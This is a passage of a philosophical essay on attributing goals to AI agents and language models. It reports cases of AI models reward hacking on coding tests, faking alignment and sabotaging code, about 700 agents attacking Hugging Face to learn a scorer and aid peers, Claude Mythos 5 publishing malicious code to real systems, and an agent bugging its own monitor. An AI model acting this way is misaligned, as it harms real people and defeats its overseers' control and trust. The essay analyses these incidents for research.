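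The surviving preferences are awkward for theories on which only recent selection gives things functions. By the end of the second stage, the agent that still went to blue diamonds had received no reward for them for 3 million steps. On such a theory, its preference may have lost its function, like the emu's wings, so that blue diamonds were no longer among its goals even though it still sought them out. It seems more sensible to count selection throughout an agent's training, at least while what it learned early on still guides its behaviour.

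### Inside a maze-solving network

Brown and Young inferred preferences from behaviour alone. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues examined the internal workings of one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5-by-5 region in the top right corner.

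They first studied the agent's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between going to the cheese and going to the corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. The researchers could predict the outcome 82.4% of the time from three distances in each maze, including the distance from the cheese to the point where the paths divided. The agent was more likely to go to cheese that was close in a straight line, even when they allowed for the length of the path. They concluded that the network pursued more than one goal, depending on the situation.

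About halfway through the network, the researchers found 11 channels that tracked the position of the cheese. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze. To check whether the network used these channels, the researchers replaced the numbers with those from a different maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the dividing point in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affected the agent mainly, but not only, through the cheese's position.

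Mini and colleagues then raised a single number in one channel, out of 32,768 at that stage of the network. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They couldn't steer it everywhere, and it was harder to send it far from the route to the top right corner. Moving the cheese itself steered the agent better than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network probably track the cheese too.

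This is much stronger evidence than finding a pattern that researchers can use to read the target's position, because here the pattern also guides the agent. But it doesn't show that the network has a desire for cheese that is separate from a belief about where the cheese is. The edit could have changed where the network represents the cheese, where it directs the agent to go, or both. In another experiment, the researchers subtracted the difference that the cheese made to the network's activity, which often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network. That suggests the activity at least partly describes where the cheese is. A pushmi-pullyu representation, with content like "cheese there, go there", would explain all these results.

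The training history supports a fairly definite content for this representation. The cheese could be in various places within the corner region, so tracking it helped the agent earn reward. Heading for the top right also helped, because it brought the agent near the cheese. These benefits explain why training preserved both tendencies. But the cheese was never far from the corner in training, so the reward did not depend on which tendency the agent would follow if the two led in very different directions. The frozen weights determine which one it follows in any given maze, but training did not select the network for how it resolves that conflict. The network may therefore represent the cheese quite determinately even though the training history leaves open which goal the whole agent has.

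### Measuring goal-directedness

Before asking which goal an agent has, we might want to measure whether it has one at all. Langosco and colleagues' formula for this is impractical for large environments. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose a measure that is easier to compute. Imagine two ways of generating a policy. One is to pick a policy at random. The other is to pick a reward function at random and then find a policy that is nearly the best for it. The goal-directedness of a policy π₀ is the ratio

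G(π₀) = P(π₀ | random reward function) / P(π₀ | random policy)

If both methods are equally likely to have been used, this equals p / (1 − p), where p is the probability that π₀ came from a random reward function. Xu and Rivera train a classifier to estimate p. A policy with p = 0.9 scores 9, and one with p = 0.5 scores 1. In a variant of the measure, the random reward functions give rewards in only a few situations, so a good policy has to plan further ahead.

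They tried the measure in artificial environments with 10 states and 4 actions. The most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state. Policies that the classifier rated as more goal-directed tended to stay put less and to move to states from which they could reach many others. This fits the idea that agents with goals keep their options open, but an agent whose goal was to stay where it was would look aimless even when it succeeded perfectly.

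Xu and Rivera call their results preliminary and acknowledge that there is no agreed standard to check them against. Like Langosco and colleagues' formula, their measure follows Dennett's intentional stance. We can't tell from a high score which goal a system has. The measure also can't distinguish DQN from a perfect imitator, since both have the same policy, so it can't detect the difference that matters to Butlin.

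Having coherent preferences isn't enough to have a goal either. A magnet pulls some metals more strongly than others, so we could score each metal to predict which of two equal pieces would move first. Unlike a magnet, Brown and Young's agents can find their way through unfamiliar mazes, but their coherent choices alone don't show that they represent the objects as things to reach.

Xu and Rivera also applied their approach to the language model Llama-2-7B. They fine-tuned some copies with feedback on every token of an answer (a token is a word or part of a word) and others with feedback on a single random token. A classifier trained on the copies' internal activity could still distinguish the two kinds of training when the copies had learned from a different set of mathematics problems. This result is relevant to goals only if sparse feedback makes a language model more goal-directed, which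 the experiment did not test.

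## When is it right to say that a language model has a misaligned goal?

Brown and Young's maze agents had at most two stages of training, and in each they earned reward by reaching an object. A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT first learns to predict text, then to imitate good answers, then to give answers that people prefer, and often also to give answers that a program can check. Each of these stages preserves parts of the network for a different effect, so the model's training history may support attributing several goals to it, or none.

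A language model's task also varies with the prompt, the text that a user or developer gives the model, whereas the CoinRun agent always had the same task. A model that writes an advertisement on request need not care about advertising afterwards. When people say that a language model has a misaligned goal, they usually mean an aim that it keeps from one task to the next or puts ahead of what the user or developer asked for.

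### What each kind of training preserves

Teleosemanticists have written little about these kinds of training, so we mostly have to apply their theories ourselves.

In next-word prediction, the training program shows the model the beginning of an existing text and adjusts the model to make the actual next word more probable. This preserves whatever helps with prediction, which can include internal states that track what the text is about. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss Othello-GPT, a small model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. A separate program could tell from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7%. If researchers alter that activity and the predicted moves change to fit the altered board, the model is using the activity to make its predictions. By Millikan's rule, the activity would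 then represent the board, because the predictions succeeded when the activity matched the board.

A model trained on lists of moves could represent only patterns in those lists, rather than the game itself. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams 2025) describes a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller in which an octopus taps a telegraph cable and learns to continue the messages without ever having seen the coconuts they mention. Williams points out that a model's states may match the world only because they match patterns in text that match the world, and the match with the text may explain the model's success. The same problem arises when an agent is trained to reach a coin that is always at the right-hand end of the level, because its success could be explained by either the coin or the location.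 Williams thinks a model could still represent the world if its success at some task depended on the match with the world, but it is hard to see how a system that handles only text could have such a task.

Even if these states are about the world, they need not be desires. Suppose the model is predicting the text of a letter from someone who wants to borrow money. A state that tracks this wish helps the model to predict the next sentence. By Shea's test, the state describes the writer, because it is useful only if the writer wants money. It would direct the model to get a loan only if training had preserved it for getting loans, and no loan ever affected the weights. Butlin's doubts about whether base models are agents give another reason to doubt that the state is a desire.

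In supervised tuning, the model learns from conversations that people wrote to show how a good assistant answers. As with the network that imitated DQN, training preserves whatever matches the examples, whether or not the answers help anyone. On Millikan's view, the model's answers may inherit the function of helping users, since people wrote the examples for that purpose. But an answer can have this function even if the model has no desire to help.

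To train a model on human preferences, developers ask people to compare answers and train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer they will prefer. They then adjust the language model to score well with the reward model, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Let π₀(y | x) be the probability that the earlier model gave to answer y after prompt x, r(x, y) the reward model's score, and β the strength of the penalty. The policy that does best is then

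π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

Suppose the earlier model gave an honest answer with probability 0.8 and a flattering one with probability 0.2, and the reward model scores the honest answer 1 and the flattering one 2. The new model is honest about 60% of the time if β is 1, but only about 35% of the time if β is 0.5. With the stronger penalty (β = 1), the model usually gives the honest answer even though this stage favoured flattery, because it retains honesty from earlier training. The model's honest answers were therefore selected for something different from its flattering ones.

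At this stage too, a good answer had a chain of effects, in that it helped the user, pleased the person who compared it with other answers, and scored well with the reward model. These effects nearly always occur together when people can judge what helps them, but not when they are mistaken. A language model could also aim at the grade itself, as the late version of o3 seemed to do.

Training on checked answers leaves less room for doubt, at least in some cases. A program runs tests on the model's code, or compares its solution to a mathematical problem with the correct one, and rewards the model if it passes. If the model always solves the problem, solving it and passing the check go together. But if it finds a way to pass the tests with code that doesn't work, it still gets the reward. In those episodes, solving the problem is like the colour of the balls in Sober's toy, because the reward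 doesn't depend on it. The habits those episodes strengthen have the function of passing the check.

Training on preferences and on checked answers also rewards a model for taking up whatever task it finds in the prompt. A model can form an aim that no prompt has given it before, such as booking a flight to Lima for a man with two cellos. Like the chameleon's new pattern, such an aim has what Millikan calls a derived function. It gets that function from the model's general mechanism for following prompts. On this theory, a language model's goal in a particular task may be much more definite than any goal it has across all its tasks.

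### The goals that make best sense of behaviour

Interpretationists ignore this history. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) describe interpretationism in *AI Wellbeing* as the claim that a system has beliefs and desires if we can suitably interpret its behaviour as rational given them. On this view, Swampman would have desires from the start, and DQN's imitator would want whatever DQN wants.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's main example is a simulated town called Smallville. A language model controls each resident, using files that store the resident's memories and plans. One resident's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The resident visited everybody in town to invite them and ask what activities they would like. Without the goal, it would be hard to explain what these conversations had in common. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that if interpretationism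 is true, agents of this kind have beliefs and desires.

Daniel Dennett holds that a system has beliefs and desires only if attributing them explains it better than treating it as a physical system or an artifact. This is his reply to the familiar objection that we can also interpret a thermometer as believing that it is warm. With a language model, we also need to compare explanations that attribute desires with explanations that attribute role-play. If one user asks a model to play a ruthless banker, it will scheme for money, and if the next asks it to play a monk, it will renounce money. We can explain each conversation by a different desire, but we can explain both by saying that the model plays whatever part it is given. For this reason, Goldstein and Levinstein think the crucial question is whether a model's outputs are stable enough that promoting goals is the best explanation of them.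 They find the behaviour of language models in games to be suggestive but not decisive evidence of this.

I think the more serious objection is that several interpretations can make equally good sense of the same behaviour. For example, a man who walks to a closed shop may want to buy something and believe the shop is open, or he may want a walk and know it is closed. A language model can tell us what it believes and wants, but those statements are also behaviour that we have to interpret.

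Teleosemantics has the opposite problem. Training could leave a model with a coherent pattern of harmful behaviour that no stage of training favoured. For example, the model might take money whenever it can, by any available means, and stop once it has some. If nothing in its training selected for getting money, and the aim doesn't come from a prompt, the theory implies that getting money is not the model's goal. This is a serious drawback for a theory of goals, since assuming that the model has this goal would predict its behaviour very well.

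### Does history matter if only dispositions cause harm?

One might conclude that people who care about safety can ignore a model's training history. A model causes harm only by what it does, so DQN and its imitator are equally dangerous once their weights are frozen.

Nobody can observe everything that a model is disposed to do. Suppose a developer gives a model 200 programming tasks and it doesn't cheat on any of them. It may never cheat, or it may cheat only when it is sure that nobody will check. Both hypotheses predict 200 honest results, so the tests don't change the odds between them. Now suppose that, in the past, one in ten models trained on tasks with faulty checks turned out to cheat in secret, compared with one in a hundred of those trained on sound tasks. The odds that this model secretly cheats are then 1 to 9 if it was trained on tasks with faulty checks, and 1 to 99 if it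 was trained on sound ones.

Developers already reason like this. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely in the company's models. It bases this partly on tests of the models and partly on the claim that their particular training processes are "somewhat unlikely" to have produced such misalignment.

An interpretationist can accept all this, because it treats the model's training history as evidence. A doctor can likewise ask whether a patient smoked without thinking that lung cancer consists in having smoked. Teleosemantics mainly contributes the advice that investigators should ask which effects of the model's behaviour led to reward, rather than what the developers hoped to reward.

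### A model that learned to cheat

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a pretrained language model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks that Anthropic had used to train its own models. The model learned to cheat. In other tests, it also cooperated with people who had harmful aims, reasoned about malicious goals of its own, pretended to be better aligned than it was, and tried to sabotage code, including the code for the study itself. After further training with chat-like prompts, it behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved when it acted as an agent.

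One could say that this model wanted to pass the checks. Its history supports this, because cheating had earned it reward when it had not done the task. A bolder proposal is that it wanted to do harm or to undermine its developers. Nothing in the programming tasks rewarded sabotage, so a teleosemanticist has no reason to attribute this second goal to it. An interpretationist might, since the misbehaviour was varied and much of it fit that goal. But the model behaved well in chat, which counts against a single stable goal, unless it was hiding the goal there and for some reason not elsewhere.

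A rival explanation is that the model had learned to play a certain kind of character. In its training texts, people who cheat probably also tend to do other bad things, so in learning to cheat the model may have learned to behave like them in other ways. The researchers have good evidence for something like this. When they presented cheating as acceptable during training, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

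This result is awkward for a simple version of teleosemantics. The model earned reward by cheating in both versions of the training, yet it ended up with very different dispositions. Someone who knew only which effects had earned reward would have predicted the cheating in both cases, but not the sabotage. To predict the sabotage, we would also need to know how the prompts had presented cheating and what the model had learned about cheats from text it was trained on earlier. These facts are part of the model's history too, but most of them are not about selection for anything the model went on to do.

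### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing them on hacking exercises, many of which had been made impossible by mistake. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt 2026), a report from the evaluation organisation METR, examined the agents' reasoning. It concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be to understand how the exercises' automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

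An agent that tries to understand a scorer is most likely doing so to get a passing score. The agents also knew that the attack went beyond their task. One of them reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." So we can't easily explain the attack by a false belief that somebody had authorized it.

But a desire for one's own passing score doesn't explain why some agents gave up their chance of passing to get information for the others. Perhaps they wanted to help their peers, or wanted the group to succeed. They may also have treated requests from other agents as instructions. A researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which could have encouraged this. Other agents seem to have joined the attack in the hope of finding something interesting, without any clear idea of how it would help.

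The figures for these motives are uncertain, because Wijk and colleagues had other AI agents do the classifying and did not have time to check the results in detail. They also noticed that the model they used tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, the classifiers found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 in helping their peers, with many agents counted more than once. When the classifiers had to choose one main motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%, though Wijk and colleagues think these two motives were often hard to separate.

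An interpretationist can cautiously say that many of these agents wanted passing scores and that some also wanted to help one another. A teleosemanticist can't yet attribute either goal, because the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. Evidence that training rewarded agents for scores they got by cheating would support attributing the first goal, and evidence that it rewarded teams would support attributing the second.

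### A false belief that explained too little

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a case in which the question was what a model believed. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 was taking part in a hacking exercise against a fictional company. The evaluators had told it that it had no internet access, but it had access by mistake, and it published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. In its reasoning, the model kept describing the internet as a simulation.

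At first Anthropic attributed the behaviour to this false belief. By September 2026 it regretted making such strong claims about what the model believed based on what the model said. Its researchers had shown other copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, and these copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged only about 1% of it in its reasoning.

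The researchers also reran the model from just before it committed to publishing the package, adding evidence that the internet was real. The model then said its target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from 11%, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of them, much as before. If a false belief had fully explained its behaviour, the model should have acted differently once it changed its mind. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route.

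Anthropic, which was assessing its own model, found no evidence of any goal beyond the exercise, though this behaviour might suggest a hidden one. It describes the faults as biased reasoning and recklessness. A model can be misaligned without having a misaligned goal. Similarly, a courier who drives across people's gardens to deliver a parcel on time has exactly the goal that the customer gave him, but he cares too little about the gardens and too easily mistakes them for places where he may drive.

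Reports from late October 2026 support this description. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested the same model in another exercise in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that when researchers replayed the most serious run and edited the model's notes to warn it about harm to real people before it began its attack, the probability that it would begin fell from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and in 5% if it had been shown explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers.

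The early warning would presumably not have deterred a model that wanted to harm people, and a model that was merely mistaken should have responded to the late evidence. A strong tendency to carry on with a plan once it has started fits both results. Other models had less of this tendency, or none. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that three others began the attack in 0% to 13% of replays from the same kind of starting point.

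Newer models have behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Training may have improved the models, or they may recognize when they are being tested. Both explanations fit the test results, but they predict different behaviour outside tests. Knowing what changed in training would help us choose between them.

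### What a claim of misaligned goals should state

*Why Did My Model Do That?* (Singh, Kroiz et al.) describes a hypothetical company that catches its coding agent putting a bug in the program that monitors the agent. This looks like sabotage, but the agent may only have been confused or made a mistake, and the company would need a different remedy in each case.

Anyone who says that a language model has a misaligned goal should say what would satisfy that goal. "Escaping the monitor" is an answer, but "being deceptive" describes a way of behaving that could serve almost any goal. They should also say whose intentions the goal conflicts with, since a model can obey its user and defy its developer. Finally, they should say whether the goal belongs to the model in general, to the model when it has a certain prompt, or to a group of agents working together.

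The behavioural evidence should come from situations where the rival explanations predict different behaviour. If the agent was confused, it should remove the bug once it understands what the bug does, and it should make similar mistakes in programs unrelated to monitoring. If it wants to escape the monitor, it should look for another way to do so when the first one fails. The claim should include how often the agent did each of these things, how it behaved when nothing was at stake for the supposed goal, and whether it probably knew it was being tested. It should also state how much of the evidence depends on what the agent said about itself, or on another model's reading of its reasoning.

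Finally, anyone who makes the claim should state what is known about the agent's training. If monitoring programs sometimes stopped the agent during training before it could finish a task, disabling them would have led to reward. That would make the goal more credible and suggest where else to expect it. If nobody has examined the training, it is better to say so than to let readers assume that it supports the claim.
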